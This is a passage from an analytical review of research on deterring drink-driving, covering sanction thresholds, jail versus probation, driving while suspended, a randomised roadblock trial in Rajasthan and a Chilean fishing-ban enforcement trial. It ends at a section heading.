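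de Figueiredo (2016), in *Throw Away the Key or Throw Away the Jail?*, carried out a similar comparison in Arkansas, where a driver just below 0.08 normally goes free. One just above it typically spends 6 to 24 hours in jail, pays a fine and loses the licence for four months, or six under a later law. In the year after the suspension ended, drivers just above the limit were 1.3 to 1.4 percentage points less likely to fail another test. The abstract nevertheless calls sanctions at the legal limit ineffective. That seems too pessimistic, because the estimates for three separate periods are almost identical, although only one of them reaches the usual standard of statistical significance.

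In North Carolina, researchers studied earlier stages of a case by comparing drivers who, by chance, had different prosecutors and judges. Prosecuting a driver after a drink-driving arrest reduced the chance of another such arrest within three years by 6.6 per cent. Among drivers who were prosecuted, conviction reduced it by 24.5 per cent. These results concern whether the driver received a sanction at all, which Nagin calls certainty, and they are much more encouraging than those for larger fines.

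### A heavier sanction at 0.15

Hansen's higher threshold, 0.15, is a cleaner test of severity. Drivers on both sides of it were well over the limit and about equally likely to have their case dismissed or be acquitted. A later conviction would also bring the same penalty whether the earlier offence was ordinary or aggravated. Someone who weighed only future consequences, as in Becker's rule, should therefore have behaved much the same on either side of the threshold, since the extra punishment was already in the past. Hansen concludes that drivers learned from experiencing a heavier punishment, an effect called specific deterrence.

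Hansen also estimates that each 10 per cent increase in sanctions cut reoffending by about 1.2 per cent, based on an average rise in sanctions of 74 per cent at 0.15. But this average gives equal weight to very different penalties. Fines and jail terms each rose by less than a tenth, and jail terms hardly changed for drivers with no earlier test, while the period without a licence quadrupled. Hansen was therefore mainly testing a longer loss of the licence at 0.15, and the result is weak evidence for bigger fines or more days in jail.

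Reoffending barely changed in the first two years, and most of the fall came in the third and fourth. This timing is also odd, because a lesson from punishment should be strongest while the memory is fresh. One possible explanation is that the licence loss at 0.15 is a revocation, so drivers must pass a driving exam to get the licence back. Some may never have done so and may have driven less for years afterwards. That would be closer to incapacitation than to deterrence, though the incapacitation would be only partial, since many people keep driving without a licence.

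In Arkansas, a reading of 0.15 used to add 60 days to a driver's suspension. De Figueiredo found no reduction in reoffending, and in the earliest period drivers above the threshold reoffended slightly more. This may not contradict Hansen's finding, because 60 days is a much smaller increase than Washington's 275, and the Arkansas comparison covered two months in the first year, long before the period in which Hansen found his effect.

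### Jail against probation

Only about 1 per cent of convicted drink-drivers in New South Wales go to prison. Sara Rahman and Don Weatherburn compared them with drivers who received suspended sentences, in a sample of more than 9,000 people sentenced between 2000 and 2018. Whether a driver went to prison depended partly on which judge happened to hear the case, and they used this chance variation to estimate the effect of prison. CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice site that rates crime programmes, reports that prison made no significant difference to drink-driving after six months, two years or five years. Among people convicted of drink-driving for the first time, prison reduced reoffending by about 5 per cent over two years, but the difference had disappeared by five years. The site therefore rates prison for drink-drivers as ineffective.

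Rahman and Weatherburn compared prison with suspended sentences, under which a driver who offends again can go to prison for the old offence as well as the new one. So they showed that prison worked no better than an explicit threat of prison, which may itself be a good deterrent. They did not compare prison with a fine, or with letting the driver go.

Denmark replaced prison with probation for most drink-drivers in 2000. Defendants saw the reform coming, which ruled out a simple before-and-after study. Michel and Hémet (2021) found that the number of cases tried dropped around the time of the change and that the kind of case changed too. According to Michel, this was partly because wealthier defendants postponed their trials until after the reform, when they might avoid prison.

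Comparing defendants tried just before the reform with those tried just after it would also mislead an evaluator. The earlier group was poorer, so any difference in later crimes might reflect money rather than prison. Michel therefore used the date of the offence, which affected a person's chance of going to prison but which nobody could change afterwards. He found that probation did not lead to more crime than prison did. Surprisingly, people given probation ended up with weaker ties to the labour market.

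The Swedish results are very different. *Do Mild Sentences Deter Crime?* (Tyrefors Hinnerich, Pettersson-Lidbom and Priks, 2016) compares drivers with readings just below and just above 0.10 and 0.15 per cent, the points at which Swedish courts become more likely to choose prison over probation. Prison here usually means a month in an open institution that staff lock only at night, or a month of electronic monitoring at home. Drivers just above the thresholds later committed about 30 per cent fewer crimes of all kinds, including drug offences and assaults, than drivers just below them.

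Prison is unlikely to explain the whole reduction in later crimes. Crossing a threshold raised the chance of a prison sentence by only 10 percentage points, yet it reduced later crimes by about 0.1 per driver. If prison were the only cause, each extra prison sentence would have prevented about one crime. Drivers in the sample went on to commit an average of only a third of a crime each, so this is possible only if the drivers whose sentences depended on the threshold were far more prone to crime than the rest. At the lower threshold, licence loss also rises from one year to two, and the driver has to qualify for a licence again.

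*Sentence Length and Recidivism* (Jansson, Pettersson-Lidbom and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, reports an even larger effect. Swedish courts never imprison drivers for readings below 0.10 per cent, and above that point the average number of days in prison rises steadily with the reading. Jansson and colleagues used this pattern to estimate that a month in prison cuts reoffending over the next five years by about 80 per cent.

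If this is right, it is the best evidence that jail deters the people who experience it. It may still be weak evidence about longer terms. A Swedish prison sentence for drink-driving is normally a month, so the average probably rises mostly because courts imprison more of the drivers with higher readings, not because they imprison each one for longer. The result also conflicts with Denmark's, and prison conditions cannot easily explain the difference, because Michel and Hémet describe Danish conditions as particularly favourable too.

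### Drivers who do not notice

A penalty can also fail because hardly anyone has noticed it, whereas most of the explanations so far have assumed that drivers know about the penalty and find a way round it. Speeding is a better offence for testing this than drink-driving, because drivers can use a speedometer to stay just under a particular speed but can't stop drinking at exactly 0.079. So the smooth spread of alcohol readings that Hansen and de Figueiredo both found across 0.08 and 0.15, with no pile-up just below either, is weak evidence of what drivers knew.

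In Finland, a speeding fine depends on the driver's income once the driver is more than 20 kilometres an hour over the limit. For most people the fine jumps at that point, and for rich people the jump can be enormous. The economist Martti Kaila looked for drivers who kept their speed just below that point and found no sign of them, even among the rich. If a rich driver faces a jump of €2,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a ticket, slowing from 121 to 120 kilometres an hour in a 100 zone saves €2 in expected fines and adds about half a minute to an hour's drive. That is worth doing even for someone who values an hour at €200. Some drivers may distrust their speedometers or think a ticket much less likely, but if many had the jump in mind, at least a few should have slowed down.

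The same drivers did respond once they had been fined. Kaila compared people just below and just above the jump in fines and found that an extra €200 cut reoffending by 15 per cent over the next six months, but the effect had disappeared after a year. This is evidence that harsher punishment can temporarily deter people who have just received it.

The economists Libor Dušek and Christian Traxler used speed camera records from the Czech Republic to study what drivers learn from a first ticket. They followed more than a million cars, including cars just below and just above the speed at which the authorities sent tickets. After a ticket, drivers' rate of speeding fell by a third and their rate of committing another ticketable offence fell by 70 per cent. Neither rate had risen again two years later. Larger fines seemed to have a slightly larger effect, but the estimate was too imprecise to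 be sure.

The 70 per cent is much larger than Hansen's 17 per cent, and the comparison groups may explain part of the difference. Drivers recorded just below the ticketing speed received no notice and may not have known the camera was there. Every driver in Hansen's data had been stopped by police and breath-tested, including those just under the limit. De Figueiredo suggests that the stop alone may have frightened some of them into better behaviour. Threshold studies of drink-driving therefore don't measure what drivers learn from the stop itself, which could be most of what they learn.

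If drivers are dodging a penalty, the designer has to block the ways they avoid it. If they have never heard of it, neither that nor a higher penalty will help, but publicity might. Hansen points out that American authorities spend heavily on advertising the 0.08 limit, and suggests also telling drivers about the higher penalties at 0.15. Records can help distinguish the two cases. People who are gaming a threshold cluster just below it if they can control what it measures, while people who have not noticed it are spread smoothly across it.

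The timing of changes in offending can help show whether a larger fine failed because drivers didn't notice it or because police responded by checking less, as in the inspection game. Tsebelis expected offending to dip before police cut their checks, but there would be no dip if drivers never noticed the fine.

### Being punished and being punished more

Most of these results fit a simple account in which the first sanction changes what a driver believes about the chance of punishment, while a heavier one mainly changes the price. Suppose a driver thinks that one drunk trip in 1,000 leads to a $1,000 fine, so that a trip costs him $1 in expected fines. Doubling the fine raises this to $2, if he hears about it. If a conviction convinces him that the true chance is one in 200, the expected cost goes up to $5 with no change in the law. (Drivers who think they have used up their bad luck will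 conclude the opposite.)

This would explain why conviction mattered in North Carolina and a ticket mattered in the Czech Republic, while larger fines did little in New South Wales. Hansen's result at 0.15 is the main drink-driving evidence against this explanation, because those drivers had all learned that police could catch them, and the ones who were punished more reoffended less. Kaila's short-lived effect is also evidence against it, as the Swedish findings may be if drivers already saw the alternative to prison as a serious punishment. A heavier sanction therefore probably has some further effect, particularly when it means losing the licence for much longer, but that effect is usually smaller and less reliable than the effect of the first sanction.

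Even a reliable effect on punished drivers would do little to reduce the number of drunk drivers in fatal crashes, because only 6 per cent of those drivers in America have a recent drink-driving conviction. If heavier sanctions cut this convicted group by 9 per cent, the reduction at Hansen's second threshold, the total would fall by about half of one per cent. Any larger benefit would have to come from general deterrence, which court records cannot measure.

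They can, however, test the assumption behind the escalation pattern, which is that people who keep offending do not respond to punishment. In Washington, 17.2 per cent of drivers who had an earlier test and a new reading just below 0.08 reoffended within four years. Crossing the limit reduced that rate by about a quarter, compared with a reduction of about 16 per cent for drivers with no earlier test. Some of the drivers with an earlier test had never been over the limit before, but the result was nearly the same when Hansen counted only those with a previous conviction. Drivers with a record were more likely to reoffend, but they also responded more to punishment.

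## Direct observation: how punished drivers carry on

Court records don't distinguish a banned driver who drives to work every day without being caught from one who takes the bus. To address this, *Observational Study of the Extent of Driving While Suspended for Alcohol-Impaired Driving* (McCartt, Geary and Nissen, 2002) used private detectives to watch 93 people who had lost their licences after a first drink-driving conviction, 57 in Milwaukee, Wisconsin, and 36 in Bergen County, New Jersey. Near the end of each suspension, a detective parked outside the driver's home for four hours on a weekday morning and four hours on a Friday or Saturday evening, and followed the driver if he or she went out.

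In Milwaukee, 34 of the 57 went out at least once during those hours, and 30 of the 34 (88 per cent) drove. In Bergen County, 22 of the 36 went out, and 8 of the 22 (36 per cent) drove. The others walked, got a lift or took public transport. The detectives later watched 28 of the Bergen County drivers again, at the same times of the week, after they got their licences back.

| Share of all drivers seen driving | Weekday morning | Friday or Saturday evening |
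|---|---|---|
| Milwaukee, suspended | 28% | 32% |
| Bergen County, suspended | 6% | 19% |
| Bergen County, licence restored | 32% | 36% |

The suspended drivers in Milwaukee drove about as much as the Bergen County drivers did with valid licences. This may mean suspension made little difference in Milwaukee, but only three drivers there got their licences back, so nobody knows how much the group normally drove. The evidence from Bergen County is better because it compares the same people during and after suspension. Nine of the 28 drove only after getting their licences back, and one drove only while suspended.

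In Bergen County, morning driving was more than 80 per cent lower during the suspension, but evening driving was less than 50 per cent lower. Most people found another way to get to work, yet half of those who went out on a Friday or Saturday evening still drove. These numbers are small, and the detectives recorded whether people drove, not whether they had been drinking. They also stopped watching at ten, before many drinkers go home.

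### Why the ban worked better in New Jersey

A driver who ignores a suspension risks only the penalty for driving while suspended. In Wisconsin the fine was $50 to $250, and judges did not have to impose it. With a 10 per cent chance of punishment, the expected fine is at most $25. For the same offence, New Jersey's courts had to impose 10 to 90 days in jail, a fine of at least $500 and at least another year without a licence.

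Offenders also differed in how likely they thought they were to be caught. McCartt and colleagues held group discussions with 37 other offenders. Most in Milwaukee thought police would not stop a car without a reason, and one building contractor kept driving as before because he thought nobody would stop his work truck. In New Jersey, most expected police to arrest them if they drove as usual. One woman would not even start the engine in her driveway to keep the battery charged. Another advertised for chauffeurs to drive her car, and a man who was getting divorced moved back in with his wife to be nearer his job.

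A few of the New Jersey offenders thought they would probably get away with driving, but said the penalties were too severe to risk it. This is some evidence that severity matters, though it rests on what volunteers said in front of one another.

The two groups of drivers were also very different, so the study can't show how much of the gap is due to the law. Wisconsin let first offenders with no other recent suspension buy an occupational licence for $40, which allowed up to 60 hours of driving a week. The study left out the quarter of potential Milwaukee subjects who had one. They tended to have cleaner records, so the drivers who remained had worse records on average. Two-thirds of the remaining Milwaukee drivers had lost their licences at least once in the previous five years, compared with a sixth in Bergen County. Bergen County's drivers also lived in richer areas, where people can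 better afford taxis, and in small towns where the local police may recognise them.

Nearly half of the Milwaukee drivers were already suspended when police arrested them for drink-driving, so they had no valid licence for the new suspension to take away. Most of their earlier suspensions were for unpaid fines or fees. These drivers were banned because they had not paid, then fined again for driving while banned, so the penalties themselves caused part of the series of failed penalties on their records. For 34 of the 57, another suspension would still be in force when the drink-driving one ended, so obeying the drink-driving ban would not have been enough to get their licence back.

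### The 75 per cent claim

People who argue that bans do not work often quote a figure of 75 per cent. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators' *Best Practices Guide to Reducing Suspended Drivers* states that "approximately 75% of all suspended drivers continue to drive". Researchers usually state the figure more cautiously. *Court Procedures for Handling Intoxicated Drivers* reports that 50 to 75 per cent of drink-driving offenders say they have driven while suspended. Parrish (2013), in *The Problem of Suspended and Revoked Drivers Who Avoid Detection*, writes "as many as 75%" and cites four studies, the earliest from 1965.

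The earliest study, *Driving Under Suspension and Revocation* (Van Oldenbeek and Coppin, 1965), examined the records of 1,326 Californians who had lost their licences for negligent driving, not drink-driving. During the ban, 33 per cent of those with a suspended licence had a crash or a traffic conviction, as did 68 per cent of those with a revoked one. (A revocation cancels the licence, so the driver has to apply for a new one.) These are minimum figures for how many drove while banned, since some people must have driven without crashing or being stopped by the police.

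A more likely origin is *Suspension and Revocation Effects on the DUI Offender* (1980), for which Hagen, McConnell and Williams sent questionnaires to 2,500 Californian drink-drivers who were getting their licences back after one or three years. The share who admitted driving during the ban ranged from 55 per cent of suspended drivers with no new entry on their records to 84 per cent of revoked drivers with a new entry. People may have hidden illegal driving from the department that licensed them, which would make these figures too low. The survey also missed everyone who had not applied to get a licence back.

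So it is believable that 75 per cent of drink-drivers drive at least once during a long ban, but this does not show that three-quarters of all suspended drivers carry on as before. Most of those who admitted driving had done so more than 20 times, which rules out a single emergency, but 21 trips in a year is fewer than two a month. The proportion also varies too much between places for one figure to apply everywhere. In the two places where detectives watched suspended drivers, 68 per cent of those who went out drove, but the rate was 88 per cent in Milwaukee and 36 per cent in Bergen County.

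### Passing a checkpoint with a cancelled card

A suspended driver who still has the plastic licence can often get through a police checkpoint. At 17 checkpoints in Sacramento in 2012 and 2013, officers recorded the licence numbers of 13,705 drivers, which Parrish later compared with the state's records. About 3 per cent of the drivers had a suspended or revoked licence, and 41 per cent of those got through undetected by showing a card that looked valid. Officers usually spent less than 30 seconds with each driver and seldom checked the database.

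Some of these drivers may have kept the card on purpose, perhaps by claiming to have lost it. Others had not been clearly told to return it. Drivers who had lost their licences for failing to show proof of insurance were especially likely to get through, and 89 per cent of them had been sent letters that did not tell them to return the card. Drink-drivers were more likely to be caught, probably because police normally take the card when they arrest them. The share of banned drink-drivers who get through a checkpoint this way is therefore lower than 41 per cent. A card reader connected to the database would let police identify banned drivers who still have their cards, without any change in the penalty.

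### Banned drivers in fatal crashes

About one in five fatal crashes in the United States involves a driver without a valid licence, including people who have never had one, according to figures quoted in *Estimation of Fatal Crash Rates for Suspended/Revoked and Unlicensed Drivers in California* (Brar, 2012). McCartt and colleagues cite a narrower figure, that 6 per cent of fatal crashes from 1993 to 1997 involved a driver whose licence was suspended or revoked. Of those drivers, 27 per cent had a drink-driving conviction in the previous three years, so banned drivers with a recent drink-driving conviction were involved in only about 1.6 per cent of fatal crashes.

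Banned drivers may still be dangerous for the amount of driving they do. Brar estimated this from two-vehicle fatal crashes, using the drivers who were not at fault as a rough sample of everyone on the road. A group that makes up 4 per cent of the drivers at fault and 2 per cent of those not at fault has a ratio of 2. In California from 1987 to 2009, the ratio was 2.23 for drivers with suspended or revoked licences and 0.86 for drivers with valid ones. By this estimate, banned drivers were 2.6 times as likely as validly licensed drivers to cause a fatal crash for the same amount of driving.

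This does not mean that the ban failed, because many of these drivers were dangerous before they lost their licences. *An Examination of the Characteristics and Traffic Risk of Drivers Suspended/Revoked* (Gebers and DeYoung, 2002) found that in the three years before their suspension, Californian drink-drivers had about twice the crash rate of validly licensed drivers. That comparison is slightly biased against the drink-drivers, because a crash can lead to a drink-driving arrest.

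### Drivers who never reapply

Many offenders do not ask for their licences back. Robert Voas and colleagues studied the records of 40 million drivers in seven large American states, three million of whom had a drink-driving conviction. Half of second offenders waited more than a year after becoming eligible to regain their licences, and a third never regained them, according to Medical Xpress' *Drivers who delay license reinstatement after suspension are often high risk* (2010). A witness in Canadian parliamentary proceedings said that about 50 per cent of convicted drink-drivers in Ontario and 30 per cent in Saskatchewan never returned to the licensing system (openparliament.ca).

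Licensing records cannot show whether all these people are driving illegally. Eight of the Bergen County drivers did not get their licences back, and the detectives saw only one of them drive during the suspension. Five did not go out at all while a detective was watching. Some people may have given up driving, or moved somewhere with better bus service.

Others may find it too difficult to return to the system. Voas suggested that many who delay have not paid their fines or finished treatment. Each condition for getting a licence back makes it harder to drive legally without making it harder to drive illegally. For a driver who doubts that police will ever stop him, strict conditions can be a reason to stay unlicensed. Those who delayed also reoffended more after they regained their licences, so the conditions may be keeping out some of the people who most need supervision.

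Banned drivers can also switch to another vehicle. *Car/Motorbike Drivers’ Willingness to Use and to Pay for Alcohol Interlock*, a study from Taiwan, found that some drink-drivers made fewer trips by car and more by motorbike after losing their licences.

### Leaving the scene

A tougher law may also lead more drunk drivers to flee after a crash. This seems to have happened in Ohio after the state changed its law in March 1983. Until then, a blood alcohol level of 0.10 per cent created only a presumption of guilt, which the driver could dispute, for example by blaming a failed roadside test on a sprained ankle. After the change, driving at that level was an offence in itself. Minimum penalties hardly changed, so the law mainly made conviction more certain.

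In *Drunken Driving, Hit-and-Runs, and Bribery*, Theroux and Umbeck (1987) analysed more than 450,000 accident reports from January 1982 to June 1983. The chance that a driver in an accident had been drinking fell by about 20 per cent. Hit-and-runs by drivers who had been drinking rose by 8 per cent while those by sober drivers fell by 15 per cent, a relative increase of 27 per cent (1.08 divided by 0.85).

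The figures cover only the hit-and-runs that police solved, about a third of the total. If officers looked harder for signs of drink after the new law, recorded drunk hit-and-runs would have risen even if no more drivers had fled. The larger figure also depends on the unexplained fall among sober drivers. Theroux and Umbeck judged that the unsolved cases were too few to cancel the overall fall in drunk driving, but they had less than four months of data after the change.

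Later research supports their suspicion. In *Hit-and-Run or Hit-and-Stay*, French and Gumus (2024) studied what happened as American states cut their blood alcohol limits to 0.08 per cent. Hit-and-run deaths rose by 8.3 per cent, according to Bonefont (2024), and Medical Xpress (2024) reported that the effect was stronger in cities and at weekends. An earlier version of the study, presented in 2015 and covering different years, put the rise at 13 to 16 per cent, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

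These studies count deaths, and nobody tested the drivers who got away, so it is only a reasonable inference that they fled because they were drunk. French suggested raising the penalty for fleeing, as Chile did in 2014. Before 2014, a drunk driver in Florida could face a lighter penalty for leaving than for staying, which is a failure of marginal deterrence. Theroux and Umbeck warned that closing off one escape could make another, such as paying the other driver to keep quiet, more attractive.

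### Refusals, bargains and bribes

A driver can also refuse the breath test, which denies the police their best evidence. *Drug use and driving behaviors among drivers with and without alcohol-related infractions* reports that 87.5 per cent of drivers who had refused a test admitted drink-driving in the past year, compared with 69.7 per cent of those who had tested positive. This suggests that habitual drink-drivers are more likely to refuse, but the survey did not examine whether heavier penalties lead more people to do so. That presumably depends on how the penalty for refusing compares with the penalty for failing. Wisconsin revoked a driver's licence for at least a year for refusing the test, compared with a six-month suspension for failing it.

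Drivers who give a sample can still bargain over the charge, or delay the case as wealthier defendants did in Denmark. Ohio's conviction rate for drink-driving fell from 50 per cent in 1979 to 39 per cent in 1982. A state study group blamed the old law and the way officials enforced it. Overcrowded courts and a shortage of jail cells gave prosecutors reasons to accept a plea to reckless driving, which usually meant a fine and perhaps a suspension. The conviction figures don't show how much of the fall came from bargaining, so any estimate is a matter of judgement.

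Charges for ignoring a ban are also often dropped or reduced, which weakens the ban. In the Californian study of negligent drivers, van Oldenbeek and Coppin found that only 44 of every 100 possible convictions for driving while banned were for that offence, and the other 56 were for lesser violations.

The evidence for bribery is much thinner. Theroux and Umbeck reasoned that a drunk driver might pay the other motorist to delay reporting a minor crash until the alcohol had worn off, so they looked at small night-time crashes in quiet places with only one other car. Of those that drivers reported late, 35 of 70 involved alcohol before the law and 4 of 13 after it. If the alcohol-related share had fallen by the same 20 per cent as in crashes generally, chance would produce four or fewer in 13 about 35 per cent of the time. Theroux and Umbeck conceded that they could draw no firm conclusion.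 Nobody in the study saw a bribe, and a driver could have waited to sober up without paying anyone.

### Driving less and more carefully

A ban can reduce driving even when most people disobey it. In the survey by Hagen and colleagues, more than 65 per cent of those who admitted driving said they had cut down, and most said they drove more carefully. Suppose a state bans 100 people who used to drive equally often. If 25 stop and the other 75 halve their driving, 75 per cent have disobeyed, but the group's total driving has fallen by 62.5 per cent.

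People may exaggerate how careful they are. One of the Milwaukee drivers sped through a red light and over a kerb while a detective followed her. The Sacramento checkpoints also suggest a smaller reduction in driving than the survey does. Drivers under suspension or revocation made up about 4 per cent of California's licensed drivers at the time and 3 per cent of the drivers at the checkpoints. If traffic at the checkpoints was typical, banned drivers were on the road about three-quarters as often as everyone else. The comparison is crude because both figures are rounded and police choose where to put checkpoints.

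Records of later offences offer some support for the survey. Hagen and colleagues followed samples of Californians convicted of drink-driving in 1974. First offenders kept their licences and second offenders lost theirs for a year. Fewer second offenders than first offenders had another drink-driving conviction in that first year, although one would expect them to do worse. By the end of the third year the two groups were almost identical, perhaps because the benefit faded once the ban ended. Third offenders, who lost their licences for three years, had the worst reconviction record over that time, although they had fewer crashes than the others in the third year.

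These groups differed from the start. As in Washington State, crashes are a better test than later convictions. Brar reports that studies by California's motor vehicle department have consistently found that drivers who lose their licences have fewer crashes, even though most keep driving. Ross (1991) reviewed the research in *License Deprivation as a Drunk-Driver Sanction* and concluded that licence loss was the only common penalty with strong evidence of reforming drink-drivers, and that even its effect was far from perfect.

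Careful driving is an unusual way to avoid being caught because it can also serve the law's purpose. A banned driver who keeps to the speed limit so that police will not stop him still breaks the law, but he is less likely to hurt anyone. The benefit is greatest if he also stays sober, but two of the New Jersey offenders admitted driving after drinking while they were suspended.

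## Controlled experiments on fines and inspections

The detectives in Milwaukee and Bergen County could see what banned drivers did, but they could not change the law or the policing to find out whether the drivers would have behaved differently. Researchers can make such changes in an experiment. If they choose at random which towns get roadblocks, the towns should otherwise differ only by chance, so the researchers can attribute a large enough difference in accidents to the roadblocks.

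### Fixed and moving roadblocks in Rajasthan

Police in the Indian state of Rajasthan agreed to such a lottery. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot at 40 police stations in 2010 and a main wave at another 183 in autumn 2011. Each station's chief first chose the three best places to catch drunk drivers and ranked them. In the main wave, the researchers then left 60 stations alone and had the other 123 run evening roadblocks once, twice or three times a week for two to three months. Officers at 63 of these 123 stations always used the top-ranked site, while those at the other 60 moved among all three sites on random days.

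Police impounded the vehicle and a court usually fined the driver 2,000 rupees. This penalty was the same everywhere, so the trial tested where and how often police check, and cannot show whether heavier penalties work. Both schedules were fixed schemes, although drivers could work out only one of them. The researchers drew up the rotation in advance, and nobody changed it in response to what drivers did.

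Across the treated stations in both waves, night accidents fell by 17 per cent and night deaths by 25 per cent relative to the untreated ones, counting the crackdown and the 90 days after it. Splitting the stations by type gives these estimates:

| | Night accidents | Night deaths |
|---|---|---|
| All treated stations | −17% | −25% |
| Moving roadblocks | −35% | −36% |
| Fixed roadblocks | −8% | −22% |

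(The last two rows are for stations that used their own officers. The top row also includes stations where a special reserve team ran the roadblocks, with slightly weaker results, which is why it is not simply the average of the other two.)

These percentages describe small numbers. A typical station had about one night accident a month, and moving the roadblocks prevented roughly one every three months. The advantage of moving roadblocks is still fairly clear for accidents. If the two schedules worked equally well, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in 77. For deaths, chance would produce a gap as large as the one in the table about half the time. The estimated fall in deaths at moving roadblocks is also imprecise, and neither estimate for fixed roadblocks is statistically significant.

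The paper's abstract attributes the 17 and 25 per cent reductions to moving roadblocks alone, although both figures are averages over every treated station. J-PAL's *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*, a summary by a research network that promotes randomised trials, also attributes the whole reduction to stations with surprise checkpoints. That is a fair reading of the accident figures, but the trial was too small to settle the effect on deaths. Fixed roadblocks may have prevented anywhere from no deaths to more than half as many as moving ones.

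Some of the accidents may also have moved to the daytime. Stations with moving roadblocks had about 6 per cent more daytime accidents than expected, which would cancel nearly half of the night-time reduction. This increase could easily be chance, but it could also be that people who could no longer find a safe road at night made their trips earlier.

Many people seem to have been avoiding the fixed sites. Officers there caught about 0.1 fewer drunk drivers a night with each week that passed, from an average of around 1.3, while the number caught at moving roadblocks hardly changed. If catches had fallen because fewer people were driving drunk, accidents at fixed-site stations should have fallen more than they did.

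Police held only 63 per cent of the scheduled roadblocks that surveyors visited, so the trial estimates the effect of ordering a crackdown, which is smaller than the effect of carrying it out in full. The AEA RCT Registry's *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (2017) also shows that the researchers registered the trial almost six years after the main wave. The late registration matters little for the comparison of fixed and moving roadblocks, which they built into the design, but more for the many smaller comparisons that they could have chosen after seeing the data.

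### How a driver learns which roads are safe

To explain these results, Banerjee and colleagues modelled each driver as a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown odds, which mathematicians call a multi-armed bandit problem. The gambler learns a machine's odds only by playing it. The driver learns whether police are checking a road only by driving along it drunk, so staying at home is safe but gives him no information about the checks.

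The driver has to judge whether a crackdown is under way and, if so, how likely he is to meet a roadblock on each road. For the second question, he acts as if he had already met a roadblock on that road a times and found it clear b times. His estimate of the risk is a/(a + b), and each new trip adds one to a or b:

after meeting a roadblock: (a + 1)/(a + b + 1)

after a clear trip: a/(a + b + 1)

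The researchers chose the starting values that best fitted the trial's data. For the second-choice road, a was about 0.99 and b about 7.3, so drivers initially expected a roadblock there on 12 per cent of nights during a crackdown. Meeting one would raise the estimate to 1.99/9.29, or 21 per cent, while a clear trip would lower it only to 11 per cent.

Drivers were much less sure about the third-choice road. They began with an estimate of 6 per cent, but a and b were both close to zero, so one clear trip would convince them that police never went there and one roadblock would convince them that police always did. A driver therefore has good reason to try the road once. He would find it clear and keep using it if police used only the best site, but would eventually meet them there too if they moved around.

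The model doesn't account for drivers warning each other about roadblocks. If they had, accidents should have dropped sharply in the first few nights after a roadblock, but Banerjee and colleagues found no such drop. This finding may be specific to rural Rajasthan in 2011. Drivers who can share a roadblock's position by phone would learn about a fixed site within minutes, and about each new position of a moving one almost as quickly.

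### Fewer drunk drivers on an unchecked road

After the crackdown, police held one last roadblock at the second-choice site of every station that would cooperate, including untreated ones. At stations where roadblocks had moved between sites, officers caught 63 per cent fewer drunk drivers than at untreated stations. At stations where police had only ever checked the best site, they caught about 32 per cent fewer, although one would expect them to catch more than at untreated stations because drivers had had months to switch roads.

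The estimated reduction at fixed-site stations shrank over time, which this average does not show. It was about two-thirds just after the last regular check and fell to nothing after 39 days. The 39-day figure is rough because it is where a straight line through results from 74 stations, treated and untreated, reaches zero. On average, police held the final roadblock only about two weeks after the last regular one.

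In the model, a driver sees no risk on any road before the crackdown. When he meets police on his first-choice road, he learns that a crackdown has begun. He thinks it has a 21 per cent chance of ending on any given night, and so a 79 per cent chance of still being on tomorrow. If it is still on, he has a 12 per cent chance of meeting police on the second-choice road, where nobody has ever checked him. His overall chance of meeting police there is therefore 9 per cent, which is enough to keep him away until he thinks the crackdown is probably over.

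So a check in one place can deter drink-driving in another if drivers do not know how far the police will go. But if drunk drivers had left both the first road and the second, it is harder to explain why fixed roadblocks did so little to reduce accidents. In the model, the drivers moved to the third road. This is an inference, because nobody ran a roadblock there at the fixed-site stations, and it rests on imprecise estimates (the weight of drivers' beliefs about the second road, a + b, is 8.3 with a standard error of 10). Fixed roadblocks may also have prevented some accidents that the trial did not detect. When the researchers ran their fitted model on simulated drivers, fixed roadblocks reduced accidents significantly, though by less than moving ones.

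Police in a place like Ohio should be careful about copying the moving roadblocks, because drivers in Rajasthan were used to almost no enforcement. Surveyors visited untreated stations on 925 nights and saw a roadblock on seven of them. Banerjee and colleagues used their model to work out how a station should schedule 20 roadblocks. Given what drivers in Rajasthan believed, the best plan was to spread them over 100 days and put 12 of the 20 away from the first-choice road. If drivers already knew the police's habits, the best plan was to hold all 20 within 20 days and put 18 on the first-choice road, because well-informed drivers would know that the other roads carried some risk. In the model, the best schedule therefore depends heavily on what drivers already believe, though nobody has tested the second plan on real drivers.

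Most of the drunk drivers caught in Rajasthan were riding motorcycles on country roads with few alternative routes, whereas a driver in a large American city may have dozens of routes home. Research on checkpoints in rich countries has mostly lacked random assignment. *Essays in Health Economics & Economics of Crime* (Matsuzawa, 2025), for example, uses bans on checkpoints that followed court rulings.

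### Selling fish during a ban

A trial in Chile recorded evasion more directly, because the researchers could send people to look for it. Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake, an overfished species, every September while the fish breed. In 2015, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak worked with the national fisheries service to vary how it enforced the ban among market vendors (*Slippery Fish*, 2022). A vendor caught selling hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

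Chilean fish vendors move between street markets in groups, with a set market for each day of the week. The researchers assigned 83 of these groups to inspections and 23 to none. Inspectors visited each inspected group either once or twice a week, and either on a regular schedule or on varying days. Separately, some districts received letters, flyers and posters asking people not to buy hake in September. Mystery shoppers, mostly women in their forties, then went to the stalls and asked for hake whether or not they could see any.

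In the researchers' model, a vendor can sell hake openly, sell it from a hiding place or not sell it. If v is the profit from a day's hake, q the chance of an inspection as the vendor sees it, F the fine, h the chance that hiding defeats the inspector, and c the cost of hiding, the three choices are worth:

sell openly: v − qF

sell hidden: v − q(1 − h)F − c

do not sell: 0

Hiding has a cost because fewer customers buy fish they cannot see. An inspection raises q, which discourages selling, but it also raises h, because the vendor sees where the inspector looks and what excuses he accepts. Suppose that a day's hake is worth $20 and hiding it costs $4 in lost custom:

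| | q | h | Sell openly | Sell hidden | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any inspection | 5% | 10% | $10 | $7 | Sell openly |
| After two inspections | 15% | 20% | −$10 | −$8 | Do not sell |
| After five inspections | 20% | 70% | −$20 | $4 | Sell hidden |

The vendor in this example stops selling hake after two inspections and starts again after five, although he now thinks inspections are more likely than ever.

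### What the inspections taught vendors

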